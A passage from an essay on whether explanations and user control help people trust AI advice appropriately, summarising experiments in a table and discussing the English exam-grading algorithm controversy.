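Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with designs that made people think for themselves, for instance by making them wait before they saw the explanation. With these designs, people accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Surveys of what people want from AI should carry little weight in judging how control and explanations change users' trust. They can show that people want control or explanations, but not that having more control or better explanations would lead people to rely on the right answers. A company may still have good reason to respect those wishes.

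The experiments support a rough division between features that help people tell right answers from wrong ones and features that mainly make them more willing or more confident:

| Feature | Effect on trust or use | Did it help people tell right answers from wrong ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Small adjustments to forecasts | Many more people chose the model | No clear sign that it did |
| A view of a simple model's workings | People followed it about as closely as before on ordinary cases | No, and people corrected one large error less |
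| Highlighted words or written arguments | People tended to accept more answers, right or wrong | Not beyond what a confidence score achieved |
| A confidence score based on past cases | People and the AI together did better than either alone | Probably |
| A warning about an unusual case | People who saw the model's workings deferred to it less when it was wrong | Yes, in the apartment experiment |
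| An explanation that is cheap to check | People accepted fewer wrong answers | Yes, in hard mazes |

Most participants did short tasks for small payments, and some learned after each answer whether they had been right. Someone who uses the same system every day for a year might learn its weaknesses or become inattentive.

The table also covers only trust in a system's answers. People affected by a system have to decide whether to trust the institution that uses it, and an explanation can rightly lower that trust. Jessica Newman gives an example in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*. Students in England learned that a simple algorithm had helped set their exam grades and had taken account of their schools' past results, an approach that favoured rich schools. They were outraged because they understood this, and many protested.

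Newman concludes that explanation will produce trust only alongside testing, independent audits and someone required to fix problems. She adds that users should not have to judge whether a system's process is good enough, or force changes when it isn't. But the students' distrust was also a sign that the explanation had worked, because it revealed a rule they had good reason to reject. A bank that explains its scores honestly should expect some applicants to trust it less, and they will be right to if its model marks people down for their postcode.
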